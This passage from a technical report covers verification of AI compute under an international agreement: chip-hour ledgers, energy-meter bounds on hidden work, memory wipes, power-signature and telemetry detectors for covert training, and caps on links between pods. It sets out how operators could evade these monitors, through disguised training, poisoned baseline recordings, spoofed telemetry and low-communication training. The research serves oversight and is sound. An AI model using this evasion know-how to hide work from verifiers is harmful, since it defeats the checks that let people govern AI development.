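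Baker and colleagues report that utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software. They propose that the verifier assume the best utilization achievable in practice, estimated from similar jobs elsewhere and models of the hardware. An honest operator that fell short of this figure would look suspicious, so they suggest helping it tune its software, perhaps with compensation, since it also saves money by running faster. An operator that secretly beat the figure would still gain hidden capacity, though its new method might cause an unexpected pattern of power use, which the verifier would look for in the next stage of checking.

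The other entries also need evidence. A meter on each server's power unit can show when the server's chips were active, and the verifier can exclude the hours when the server was idling. The verifier can calculate the number of declared operations from the model's design, or re-run part of the job and count them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that a re-run can reproduce inference bit for bit, given the software and hardware settings and a record of how many requests the chips had processed together.

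Some of the declared work may have nothing to do with AI, since the same chips also run weather models and other simulations. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such jobs to ordinary processors or devising a separate check for each kind. If a job is not sensitive, the operator could show it to the verifier. The verifier can also consider whether the declared work is plausible. For example, an AI company that claims to have spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather models would need to explain why.

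The verifier can also reduce the remainder by giving idle chips something to do. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* describes puzzles made of long chains of arithmetic, in which each step squares the result of the step before.<br>

More hardware cannot speed up a single chain, so its length sets a minimum time for completing it. To keep a whole chip busy, the method in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) runs many chains at once and merges their proofs so the verifier can check them together. A chip working on the verifier's puzzles has less time for secret work. But the puzzles use electricity without producing anything useful, and they run on hardware that the operator controls and the verifier has no reason to trust.

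### How far an energy reading can limit hidden work

The UN Scientific Advisory Board listed the amount of computing among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future. That looks optimistic given the ledger, which counts chip-hours but not how hard the chips worked. An electricity meter might provide that information, since every operation uses energy and the operator cannot fake a reading from a meter that the verifier controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computing such a meter can rule out.

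They assume that the meter is perfect and that the verifier has confirmed the declared work by other means. The energy used over some period is then

E = aD + bH + O,

where D is the number of declared operations, H the number of hidden ones, a and b the average energy that each kind costs, and O the overhead, meaning the power a chip draws whether or not it computes. The verifier knows E and D. It does not know a, b or O exactly, only the range in which each can lie.

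The verifier can raise an alarm only if E is higher than any honest run could explain. The most an honest run could use is a_max × D + O_max. A cheating operator does best if its declared work, its hidden work and its overhead all use as little energy as possible. The most it can then hide is

H = [(a_max − a_min) × D + (O_max − O_min)] / b_min.

The first term in the brackets usually matters most. The less certain the verifier is about how much energy the declared work needs, the more energy the operator can divert without raising the total above a level consistent with honest operation. The operator can also divert more energy undetected when there is more declared work.

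The chip's spare capacity sets a second limit on hidden work. If the declared work fills a share h of the chip's capacity, only 1 − h is free. The true limit is the smaller of the two limits. Kimpson and colleagues call it β and express it as a fraction of all the operations the chip could have performed in the declared work's number format during the period. A β of 0.1 means that the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to a tenth of the chip's capacity.

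The size of β depends on how much the energy per operation varies, so Kimpson and colleagues measured it on Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020. The number format made the largest difference, with the most precise format they tested using 13.5 times as much energy per operation as the least precise. The values being multiplied changed the energy per operation by a factor of 1.9, because they determine how many transistors switch. The location the chip fetched its numbers from changed it by only 4%, although they expect a larger effect in work that is limited by memory. They could not vary the voltage, so they took a factor of about 1.5 from the literature.

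If the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each declared operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). To measure the energy used by hidden work, the researchers added increasing amounts of it to a fixed job in a ten-second window and recorded how much the total energy rose. The hidden work that needed the least energy used 8-bit numbers and took 0.51 picojoules per operation. The overhead could vary by 41.2 watts. With these figures, the energy limit is 2.14h + 0.26 and the capacity limit is 2(1 − h), with a factor of 2 because the chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast. The two lines cross at h = 0.42, where both limits equal 1.16.

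In the worst case, then, the meter cannot rule out that the chip performed more hidden operations than it could have performed by doing declared work for the whole period. This worst case is close to ordinary conditions, since a chip at 40% utilization has an h of about 0.4. In practice the operator could not use all of the other 60%, because the chip spends some of it waiting for memory or for other chips.

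The 1.16 figure is an upper limit that perhaps no real schedule can reach. To find out how much an operator could actually hide, the researchers ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The hidden work used between 0.19 and 0.41 of the chip's capacity, and every cheating run passed the energy test. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, which is far too loose for the ledger.

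Further information tightens the limit. Each row of this table adds a condition to those above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper limit on β |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as a measured AI workload | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 |

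Re-running the declared work helps because the verifier can measure how much energy it uses instead of allowing for a wide range. The figure of 0.34 assumes that the verifier's chips and the operator's differ by 0.05 picojoules per operation. Four A100s agreed to within 2–3%, which supports that assumption for chips of the same model. Chips from different makers might differ by 0.2 picojoules per operation, which would raise the limit to about 0.54. The verifier must also know the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran, since it affects the voltage and therefore the energy. Without it, re-running the work barely helps, and β stays near 1. No method for reading the clock speed independently is ready for use, although an antenna beside the rack might work.

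The drop to 0.071 assumes that each hidden operation uses at least 2.53 picojoules, the lowest energy the researchers measured in parts of a real language model. Multiplying zeros uses the least energy of any operation, about a fifth as much, but is of no use to anyone. The researchers do not claim that all useful work takes at least 2.53 picojoules, and a verifier would have to justify the assumption for whatever violation it has in mind. A milder assumption is that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, as training a leading model probably would. This lowers the first figure in the table from 1.16 to 0.66, and the second from 0.34 to 0.23.

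Kimpson and colleagues give no limit for a whole facility, where many chips share power and cooling and the operator decides how to spread the work among them. For a sense of scale, suppose the limit of 0.059 applied to each of the 100,000 chips in the example. The meters could then miss about 1.5 × 10^25 operations a month, or 1.9 × 10^26 a year. So even if every condition held, energy readings could not rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over a year.

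Estimates might be worse in a real installation, because the researchers read the energy from a counter on the chip, whereas a verifier would use an external meter, which also picks up losses in the power supply and the cooling. Baker and colleagues suggested in 2025 that modeling might relate power to operations with small error bars for any given workload, but warned that coarser metering adds error. Meters on individual chips would be more precise than one for the building, but fitting them could require changing the servers' design.

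The energy limit might be tightened, because the calculation uses only total energy and changes in power over time may contain more information. If confirmed work completely fills a chip's time, β is zero whatever the meter reads, because no time is left for anything else. Better evidence about how fully the declared work occupied the chips would therefore improve both the ledger and the energy limit.

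### Memory challenges and memory wipes

The ledger is likely to leave some chip-hours unexplained. To use them for a long secret training run, the operator has to store the half-trained model between sessions. A verifier that can check or erase what the machines hold in memory makes such a run much harder.

A memory challenge requires a machine to answer a question about the contents of its memory within a time limit. The verifier might ask for a few randomly chosen pieces of the model that the operator says is loaded. Without the time limit, the machine could fetch the answer from elsewhere. According to Cankaya, a server reads its own working memory in roughly 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching data from another server over a fast network takes 1 to 2 microseconds. A verifier with a precise enough clock close to the server should be able to detect the difference.

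A memory wipe uses the same kind of question to show that the memory holds nothing else. The verifier has the operator fill all the memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. Random data cannot be compressed, so the operator can't store it in less space and keep a model in the rest. If the machine returns every piece correctly and in time, the verifier can be confident that almost all of its memory held the random data and that whatever was there before is gone.

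The engineering firm Amodo Design has run first tests of this method. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey calculates that sending the random data over a network would take too long, because a rack holds about 500 terabytes, which would need two to three hours on a typical fast link. Amodo instead sends a short starting value, from which the machine generates the data itself. Each new piece is a hash, a scrambled digest, of earlier pieces. The verifier follows the same procedure but needs to compute only the parts its questions depend on.

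This saves time but creates a loophole, because the operator could keep the recipe, leave the memory free and compute each answer on demand. Amodo closes it by asking only for pieces that take too long to rebuild. The tests allowed one millisecond for an answer, in which the server's main processor could compute about 40,900 hashes, so the questions covered only pieces that need at least 65,536. Filling 130 gigabytes with such pieces in one block would take about 61 hours, because the machine would have to compute more than 2,000 hashes for every one it kept. Dividing the memory into smaller blocks and working on them in parallel greatly reduces that time.

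Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory as well as an attached disk. It then measured speeds on a server with Nvidia's H200 chips. Scaled up to one compute tray of a GB200, a newer Nvidia system, the results imply that wiping the working memory would take 43 minutes. This figure corrects an earlier estimate that left out part of the security requirement. Cankaya also expects the process to take tens of minutes for a whole pod, whose servers can all fill their memory at the same time.

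Disks are much slower. Amodo's one-terabyte test drive was rated at 4,000 megabytes per second but slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes, and filling it took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system would take over 24 hours, though writing to several drives at once might shorten this. The time a wipe takes limits how often a verifier could demand one. A weekly 43-minute wipe takes up 0.4% of the operator's computing time, while a weekly 24-hour wipe takes up 14%. Amodo is therefore considering data centers in which the disks sit apart from the computing trays, so that the verifier could wipe the working memory often and monitor the link to the disks.

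All the connected machines have to be wiped at the same time, or the operator could move its data from one to another and back. At present, the time limit of one millisecond doesn't prevent this, because it leaves plenty of time to fetch data from a neighboring server. Either the operator would have to disconnect the pod from everything else, or the verifier would need a much stricter time limit. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can tell one server's memory from another's.

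The estimate for the GB200 is a calculation, and Amodo has not yet wiped a complete pod. It is still working out how long the questioning would take. There is also no method yet for the memory in network switches. Some memory in each machine must be left unwiped because it holds the software that carries out the wipe. Amodo hopes to keep this below one gigabyte. If every tray kept that much, 200 trays could together preserve a model with 100 billion weights, so the verifier would also have to inspect the remaining software or prevent the trays from pooling their unwiped memory.

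## Telling training from inference by power draw and chip telemetry

Changes in a chip's power draw over time can show what kind of work it is doing, which the total energy that Kimpson and colleagues used for their limit cannot. Training repeats the same cycle, while inference does not. Four studies from 2026 tested whether this difference could expose an operator that trains a model on chips declared for inference. The researchers took or simulated readings on the chip, on its supply cable, and at the meter for the whole building.

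### Why training has a rhythm

Power draw rises and falls rhythmically during pre-training because the chips alternate between computing and pooling gradients. Each chip draws far more power while computing, and because thousands of chips switch phases together, their swings add up. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while pooling. A cycle often takes about a second, though some jobs need several seconds. In the simulation model in Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), computing takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle.

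Inference also has steps, one for each token, but the serving software adds and removes users' requests at every step, so the steps vary and no single frequency stands out. Servers that run separate copies of a model also aren't synchronized. If 10,000 servers each swing by one kilowatt in unison, the building's power swings by 10,000 kilowatts. If they swing independently, most of the swings cancel, and the total typically varies by only about 100 kilowatts (one kilowatt times the square root of 10,000). Inference does have a slower pattern, which *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) traces to users' activity over the day and the week, but it is too slow to be confused with a one-second cycle.

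A chip training a model alone doesn't have to wait for other chips, but it still draws current differently than it does during inference. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the clearest sign of training is the weight update at the end of each step. The update mainly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the arithmetic units have little to do and the current dips briefly.

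### Who controls each reading

| Where | What the verifier gets | Who controls the reading | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the chip | Power, temperature, memory use and similar readings, about once a second | The operator, unless special hardware protects them | Software on every server |
| Supply cable | Current, up to ten million times a second | The verifier, if it can guard the probe | The inside of every server |
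| Building meter | Total power, at least twice a second | The verifier, but the operator controls everything between the meter and the chips | The main power cable |

Chip telemetry is the easiest option, because Nvidia's chips already report it and reading it does not slow them down. But the readings pass through the operator's software, so the operator could replace them with readings from a permitted job. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) therefore call for three protections: a tamper-resistant way to read the values, a cryptographic signature on the data sent to the verifier, and a check at start-up that nobody has altered the monitoring software. Kimpson and colleagues point out that such tamper-resistant readings do not yet exist.

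A probe on the supply cable avoids this problem. It is a coil clamped around the cable that senses the current's magnetic field, so no data pass through the operator's chip or software. The verifier would have to install one in every server and probably keep staff on site to guard them. The operator may also worry that the probes will expose its secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical traces to recover a model's design and even its weights. A slower probe might reveal less, and accuracy fell only from 97% to 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp cut their sampling rate by a factor of 256, to 38,000 readings a second.

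A power meter for the whole building is much easier to install and guard, and it reveals less about any one job, but it shows the verifier only the total power draw of everything running there.

### Detectors that learn what training looks like

A verifier can build a detector by running many examples of training and of other work, recording the readings, and using them to fit a classifier, a program that learns to tell the two apart. It can run these examples on its own chips, without the operator's help.

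Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier for chip telemetry. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data center chip, and recorded nine readings every second. The jobs included training, inference, scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The classifier is a random forest, which runs each recording through 400 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions, and takes the most common result. It classified 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly and mislabeled 3.06% of non-training windows as training. When the researchers tested it on a type of chip that was not in the examples it learned from, it still scored above 99% on undisguised jobs, so a verifier may not need examples from every model of chip.

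Rahman and Tajdari also ran non-training jobs in 286 configurations and measured how much arithmetic each did per byte fetched from memory. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range typical of training. A snapshot of how hard a chip is working therefore cannot separate training from other jobs, and the classifier has to use changes over time.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured power draw with a probe on the supply cable of a single H200 chip. They ran 17 openly available models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, in inference and three forms of training, along with 25 non-AI jobs. They recorded each workload ten times, which gave 930 five-second traces. Their classifier first decides whether a trace shows AI work and then whether that work is training. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data, whereas always guessing the most common answer would have scored 55%.

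The inference in these recordings consisted only of reading prompts (prefill). Prefill is the part of inference that most resembles training, because both keep the arithmetic units busy, so the test was demanding. But the 97% figure does not cover generating tokens, which a data center that serves users also spends much of its time doing.

### Finding the rhythm at the building's meter

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham searched for the rhythm directly. The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. Every training step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheated chip or a congested link changes the pace of the whole run for seconds or hours. In their simulations, a test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

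They solved this with a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then looks for the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, that has the highest score:

V = (total strength along the path − total size of the jumps) / number of frames.

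Strength is the logarithm of the power at the chosen frequency divided by the typical power in that frame. A jump is a change in frequency from one frame to the next, measured in steps of 1/16 Hz. Training scores high because a strong frequency persists and changes slowly. Inference produces scattered peaks that a path can connect only by jumping, and the jumps cancel the gain in strength.

The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1% of five-minute windows without the main training run would exceed it. The detector then found every undisguised run when the drift was small, and 96% at the strongest drift they tried. The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection dropped to 32%, because each average covers about one full cycle of computing and waiting and smooths out the difference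 between them. Operators' existing meters may be too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data center with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, where the monitoring system polls even critical equipment only about every three seconds.

All of these results come from simulated power readings. The training part of the simulation follows Ko and Zhu, who took their figures from published measurements but could not check their model against a real facility because companies keep such data private. The team built the inference part itself and has not compared it with real measurements. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) provides public power recordings of training and inference on H100 chips, at ten readings a second, but it also relies on a model to estimate a whole facility's power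 from server measurements.

Meta's experience confirms that the swings are large at the scale of a building, but also shows that they can disappear for innocent reasons. Sudden swings can damage generators and destabilize the grid, so operators have good reason to smooth them. Ardestani and colleagues report that smoothing completely removed the training pulses from a very large cluster's power draw while slowing the work by less than 3%. Jensen and colleagues built a system that does the same with a battery for each rack. If batteries do the smoothing, the verifier can put its meter between them and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, which must charge and discharge in time with the training. For other kinds of smoothing, the parties might have to agree on when the operator may use them.

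A detected rhythm does not prove that a model was trained, since five harmless loads set off every decision rule in the same study. Better software cannot fix this, because a detector that reads only power cannot distinguish two jobs that draw it in the same pattern. Detection also depends on the size of the run. The training run took up 90% of the AI power in the main simulations, and the detector still found it at 20%, but the 10^24 FLOP run in the earlier example would occupy only 1% of the chips for a month.

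### Flagging whatever the operator did not declare

A verifier can also train a detector to recognize permitted work and treat everything else as suspicious. Scher and Thiergart described this approach. Kimpson, who calls it the signature check, later tested it on 23.4 hours of electrical current measurements from one H200.

The verifier first gets temporary access to the operator's chip and records the declared work, which in this test was reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle. The detector, an isolation forest, is trained on these recordings. It repeatedly splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate each five-second window from the rest. Unusual windows need fewer splits and get higher scores. The threshold is set using a second set of recordings, so that 95% of permitted windows score below it. The monitor raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive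 windows exceed the threshold, so a single odd window doesn't trigger it.

The detector was built without examples of training, yet it found all 188 hidden episodes. The shortest lasted five seconds, and detection typically took three seconds. The margin was thin, however. With a threshold of 0.629, permitted windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and everything else scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The recordings used to build a detector also have to cover several days. One that Kimpson built from a few minutes of a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

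| | Classifier | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Examples of training and of other work | Recordings of the declared work |
| Source of the recordings | Usually the verifier's own chips | The operator's chips |
| Meaning of an alarm | This looks like training | This is not the declared work |
| Main weakness | Work that was missing from the examples | Recordings that are incomplete or corrupt |

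Kimpson also trained a classifier on the same chip. Like the signature check, it found all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms in under half an hour of declared inference, while the signature check raised none. Classifiers that Kimpson built from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings did worse. One trained on examples of disguised training caught all three runs in which training and inference shared the chip, but it also labeled every window of permitted prompt reading as training. Another, trained without disguised examples, mislabeled only 2.4% of those windows but missed one of the three runs entirely. Differences in equipment and software between Kimpson's tests and Gargiulo and Kulp's may partly explain the worse results. But a verifier that brought a classifier from its own laboratory could not have known in advance whether to expect false alarms or missed training.

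The signature check suits a rule that requires the operator to declare all its work, because it tests whether anything else ran. But it also reacts to harmless work. When the chip ran undeclared jobs unrelated to AI, the check was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while the classifier raised no alarm. An operator with hundreds of different jobs would have to let the verifier record every one, and Kimpson did not test the method with that many.

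### Loud and silent failures

Kimpson found that bad recordings can make the signature check fail in two ways. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms during permitted work, so the verifier notices that something is wrong. For example, when the recordings contained no idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. In a silent failure, the monitor raises no alarms during permitted work but also misses hidden training, so the verifier can't tell it from a working monitor by its output.

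The monitor can fail silently even when no one cheats. In one test, Kimpson trained the detector only on token generation but included idle time in the second set of recordings, which fixes the threshold. The detector gave the unfamiliar idle windows high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. Hidden training scored below the new threshold, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms. An operator could cause the same failure on purpose by training while the verifier makes its recordings. Since the threshold is set so that the top 5% of windows in the second set score above it, a share of training close to 5% in that set was enough to hide one kind of disguised run completely.

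The verifier can expose such failures by running a job it knows to be training and checking whether the monitor flags it. A working monitor flagged every window of this test, while the monitor with the misplaced idle time flagged only 0.17% of them, so one test would have revealed the problem. The test would not have revealed that a small amount of training had contaminated the recordings used to set the threshold. The monitor with that flaw missed the disguised run but still flagged over 99% of ordinary training, because ordinary training differs so much from the permitted work that it exceeds even a threshold that is too high.

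Kimpson concludes that the test job must resemble permitted work as closely as the hidden work would. The verifier therefore still needs examples of disguised training, but only to test the detector, not to train it. It must also witness the recordings under conditions in which the operator cannot train a model. Nuclear arms inspectors face a similar problem, since comparing a warhead with a reference item proves little unless the reference item is genuine.

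### Training in disguise

All four studies also tested training that the researchers had disguised as permitted work. The table shows how often the detectors caught kinds of disguise that were absent from their training data.

| Study | Kinds of disguise | Detection | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip telemetry | 20 | 92% on average, 43% for the hardest | No figure |
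| Gargiulo and Kulp, supply cable | 4 | At least 99% for three, 48–88% for the fourth | 28–69% of training speed |
| Kimpson, supply cable | 5 | At least 99.9% of five-second windows | No figure |
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated meter | 8 | At least 95% in 43 of 46 settings, 27% for the strongest form | 93% more computing for the strongest form |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies used different disguises and counted detections differently. Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier the hardest. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises and then trained the classifier to recognize them. In the last round, the disguises exploited knowledge of the classifier's inner workings, and up to 94% of the training went undetected. After the classifier was trained on some disguises of this type, it caught 43% to 87% of the others. A verifier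 would therefore have to keep its classifier secret and update it often. Detection was above 99% for disguised jobs that used several chips at once.

Some disguises also increased power draw outside the AI chip. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop computer's telemetry with readings from a meter on its wall socket and found that several disguises made the computer's ordinary processor work much harder. The rest of the computer, excluding the AI chip, then drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for undisguised jobs. The chip's telemetry does not cover this power draw, so a verifier that combines chip telemetry with wall-socket readings can catch runs that either would miss alone.

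Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of their hardest disguise to at least 98% by adding a rule that checks for the brief dip during an update. They designed the rule after studying that disguise, so the figure is a less reliable guide to detecting disguises nobody has thought of yet.

The extra computing a disguise requires matters as much as the detection rate. An operator that loses 69% of its training speed must occupy 1,000 chips for over three months to finish a run that would have taken one. That gives the verifier more time to detect the run and leaves a larger gap in the ledger of chip-hours. At the simulated building meter, the strongest disguise hid 73% of five-minute windows, but 87% of such runs still set off an alarm within a day, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. The remaining 13% would have escaped, but they would have needed 93% more computing for the same result.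 That last figure comes from a model with only 30 million weights and could be quite different for a leading model.

### From a false-alarm rate to alarms per day

A detector that seems accurate on one chip can overwhelm inspectors when a facility uses one for every chip. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, Meta's 83,000 chips would produce

83,000 × 24 / 8.8 ≈ 226,000 false alarms a day.

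Even this number is uncertain, because the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and ran declared inference for less than half an hour. The detector raised no false alarms during that inference, but the period was so short that the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 an hour, or 12.5 million a day across the facility. For the facility to have only one false alarm a day, each chip's detector could raise only one every 227 years.

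A verifier could not investigate so many alarms one at a time, but because a large training run uses many chips at once, it could wait until an unusual number are in alarm together. If each of the 226,000 daily false alarms lasted ten seconds, about 26 of the 83,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment by chance, and a hidden run on 1,000 chips would stand out clearly. This works only if false alarms occur independently. A software update that changes how every chip behaves could set off thousands at once, and none of the four studies tested a detector on enough chips to find out how often that happens.

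A building meter needs only one detector, so it raises far fewer false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, it would raise about three a day. The test that combines a whole day's windows would raise one every two or three years, if real facilities behave like the simulated ones.

### What remains untested

The experiments were small. The two studies with current probes each used one chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights. Rahman and Tajdari trained models of up to 70 billion weights, but on no more than eight chips in a single server. None of these studies tested a verifier's meter on a real cluster. Larger jobs may well be easier to recognize, since more chips have to work in step, but a data center runs a much wider variety of permitted work than these tests included.

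These studies also did not test the most determined opponents. Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to the detector. The simulated operator at the building meter knew how the detector worked but could choose only from disguises the researchers had thought of. Rahman and Tajdari let the two sides respond to each other, but their disguises used standard AI software. An operator with a state's resources could rewrite the programs that control the chip itself.

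None of the four studies reports separate results for reinforcement learning, which may be the most important gap. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the generation and training phases of each round make different demands on the chips, but *NgramRL* (2026) reports that generation can take up more than 70% of a round. A five-second recording from that phase contains no weight update, so a classifier that relies on the update would detect only inference. The signature check might not flag it either, because token generation is declared work.

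The detector on the building's meter looks for cycles between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds long, but a round of reinforcement learning can take much longer. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of energy use in training, notes that the longest answers hold up the whole process and can approach 32,000 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, one such answer takes over ten minutes. The training phase of each round might still show the cycles the detector looks for, but only if it lasts long enough and happens in the same building. If the training happens at another site, the regular arrival of new weights over the network cables may reveal more than the chips' power draw.

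## Limiting the links between machines to block large training runs

Power readings can only reveal forbidden training, but slowing the links between pods can help prevent it by making a large training run take too long to be worth starting. A tight cap on traffic between pods severely slows training across many pods but barely affects inference, because copies of a model in training have to pool their gradients after every step, while copies that serve users have nothing to pool.

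Kulp and colleagues proposed this idea in 2024 as a "Fixed Set", a small group of chips with fast links to each other that cannot easily connect to any others. Scher and Thiergart estimated that chips manufactured with this restriction were three to five years away. They suggested getting the same effect with existing chips by slowing the network equipment between pods, which they thought possible in under two years. Inspectors and cameras could confirm the arrangement without access to any code. Because network equipment is easy to replace, the parties could lift this speed limit if large training runs became safe, but a government that abandoned the agreement could remove it just as quickly.

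### How large the gap is

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin estimate the difference in traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a full set of gradients is 1.34 terabytes. Each copy of the model must send one set and receive another at every step, which comes to about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second if a step takes ten seconds.

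The estimate for inference assumes that each chip processes at most about 10,000 tokens per second. A group of 72 chips then processes at most about 720,000 tokens per second, or 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second at two bytes per token. Training needs about 10^11 bytes per second, compared with about 10^6 for inference.

Equipment makers already design for the difference between training and inference. In a guide to building AI clusters from Lenovo servers, Cisco (2025) treats the network adapters that link the servers' AI chips as optional for pure inference. For training and fine-tuning, it calls for at least 200 gigabits per second per chip.

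A cap could be set anywhere between the two levels. Scher and Thiergart worked out an example using Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, and assumed pods of 128 chips. In ordinary training, each pod would have to send 131 gigabytes per second and receive as much, while inference would need about 85 kilobytes per second. But an operator trying to evade the cap would use training methods that communicate less. Scher and Thiergart therefore allowed for exchanges 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, which reduces the training figure to 13.1 megabytes per second. To slow even that run a hundredfold, they suggested a cap of 125 kilobytes per second (one megabit per second).

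The cap leaves little room above the 85 kilobytes per second that inference needs. Inference has become faster since 2024, and the 72 chips in the DeepSeek estimate would need more than ten times the cap. Compression could solve this for text. Scher and Thiergart think tokens could probably be compressed to less than one bit each, and the 72 chips would then need less than 90 kilobytes per second.

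### A test on two servers

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the mechanism in July 2026 on two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. A program on each server read the network counters every 15 seconds. When the researchers fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights across both servers, traffic between the servers averaged about 1 gigabyte per second, and 2 to 3 in some runs. During inference with a 70-billion-weight model, traffic averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. The researchers proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second, which is about 100 times the inference average and a thousandth of the 1-gigabyte fine-tuning average.

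Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested images and video, because Scher and Thiergart had worried that a cap might rule these out. With one request every two seconds, image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second. Short videos caused less traffic, since the chips spend much longer computing each one. Both stayed under the limit, but image generation left little room for a busier server. They therefore recommend setting the limit according to the kind of inference each cluster runs.

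Loading a model did exceed the limit. At 1 megabyte per second, the weights of DeepSeek-R1, stored at two bytes each, would take over 15 days to load. Scher and Thiergart calculate that loading Llama would take 75 days under their own stricter cap. They suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. An operator could also use these full-speed periods to exchange gradients, though with ten-second steps it would have to train for about 17,000 steps between exchanges. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check them first. They also point out that loading only brings data into a pod, whereas pods that train together must also send data out. The verifier could therefore relax the cap on incoming data and keep the one on outgoing data.

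### Training that rarely communicates

The main threat to the mechanism is training that needs much less communication between machines. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* warned in 2023 that large-scale training over slow links might become possible, though it would be substantially slower and more expensive. It suggested that regulators might then have to control the high-capacity switches that join machines into a fast network.

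The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each copy of the model trains alone for hundreds of steps before the copies combine their accumulated changes. Researchers are developing such methods so that distant computers can train one model together, but an operator could also use them to get around a cap.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran DiLoCo on their two servers with one exchange every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The traffic changed from a steady 2 gigabytes per second to spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, with nothing in between. The spikes were still at least 150 times the proposed limit, so they triggered the alarm.

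An operator could avoid the spikes by spreading each exchange over a longer period. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, already lets the chips compute while they exchange data. At a steady 1 megabyte per second, 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours to transfer. The ordinary run would transfer its 10 terabytes in about an hour and a half at 2 gigabytes per second. On these rough figures, a hard cap would have slowed the DiLoCo run about twentyfold, well short of the hundredfold that Scher and Thiergart aimed for. The prototype's second alarm went off at 2 gigabytes in an hour, and staying below that would have stretched the transfer to 50 hours.

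How far traffic can fall for a leading model is uncertain. Scher and Thiergart cite a DiLoCo experiment in which a model with 150 million weights did about as well as with ordinary training, despite 500 steps between exchanges. In a later experiment with 1.1 billion weights, results were slightly worse even with 125 steps between exchanges. Another method compressed gradients 117-fold without harming the result, but only in fine-tuning. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 design for a capped data center, cites INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion weights whose developers cut this traffic roughly 400-fold. Scher and Thiergart expect that combining rare exchanges with compression could cut traffic 10,000-fold, though they call this a rough estimate.

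The next table applies these reductions to the 671-billion-weight model under three proposed caps, assuming each pod can hold a full copy of the model, a step takes ten seconds, and the chips keep computing during exchanges.

| Cap per pod, each direction | Ordinary training | 400 times less traffic | 10,000 times less traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 kilobytes per second (Scher and Thiergart) | 1,000,000 times slower | 2,700 times slower | 110 times slower |
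| 1 megabyte per second (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 130,000 times slower | 340 times slower | 13 times slower |
| 125 megabytes per second (Lucid Computing) | 1,100 times slower | 2.7 times slower | No slowdown |

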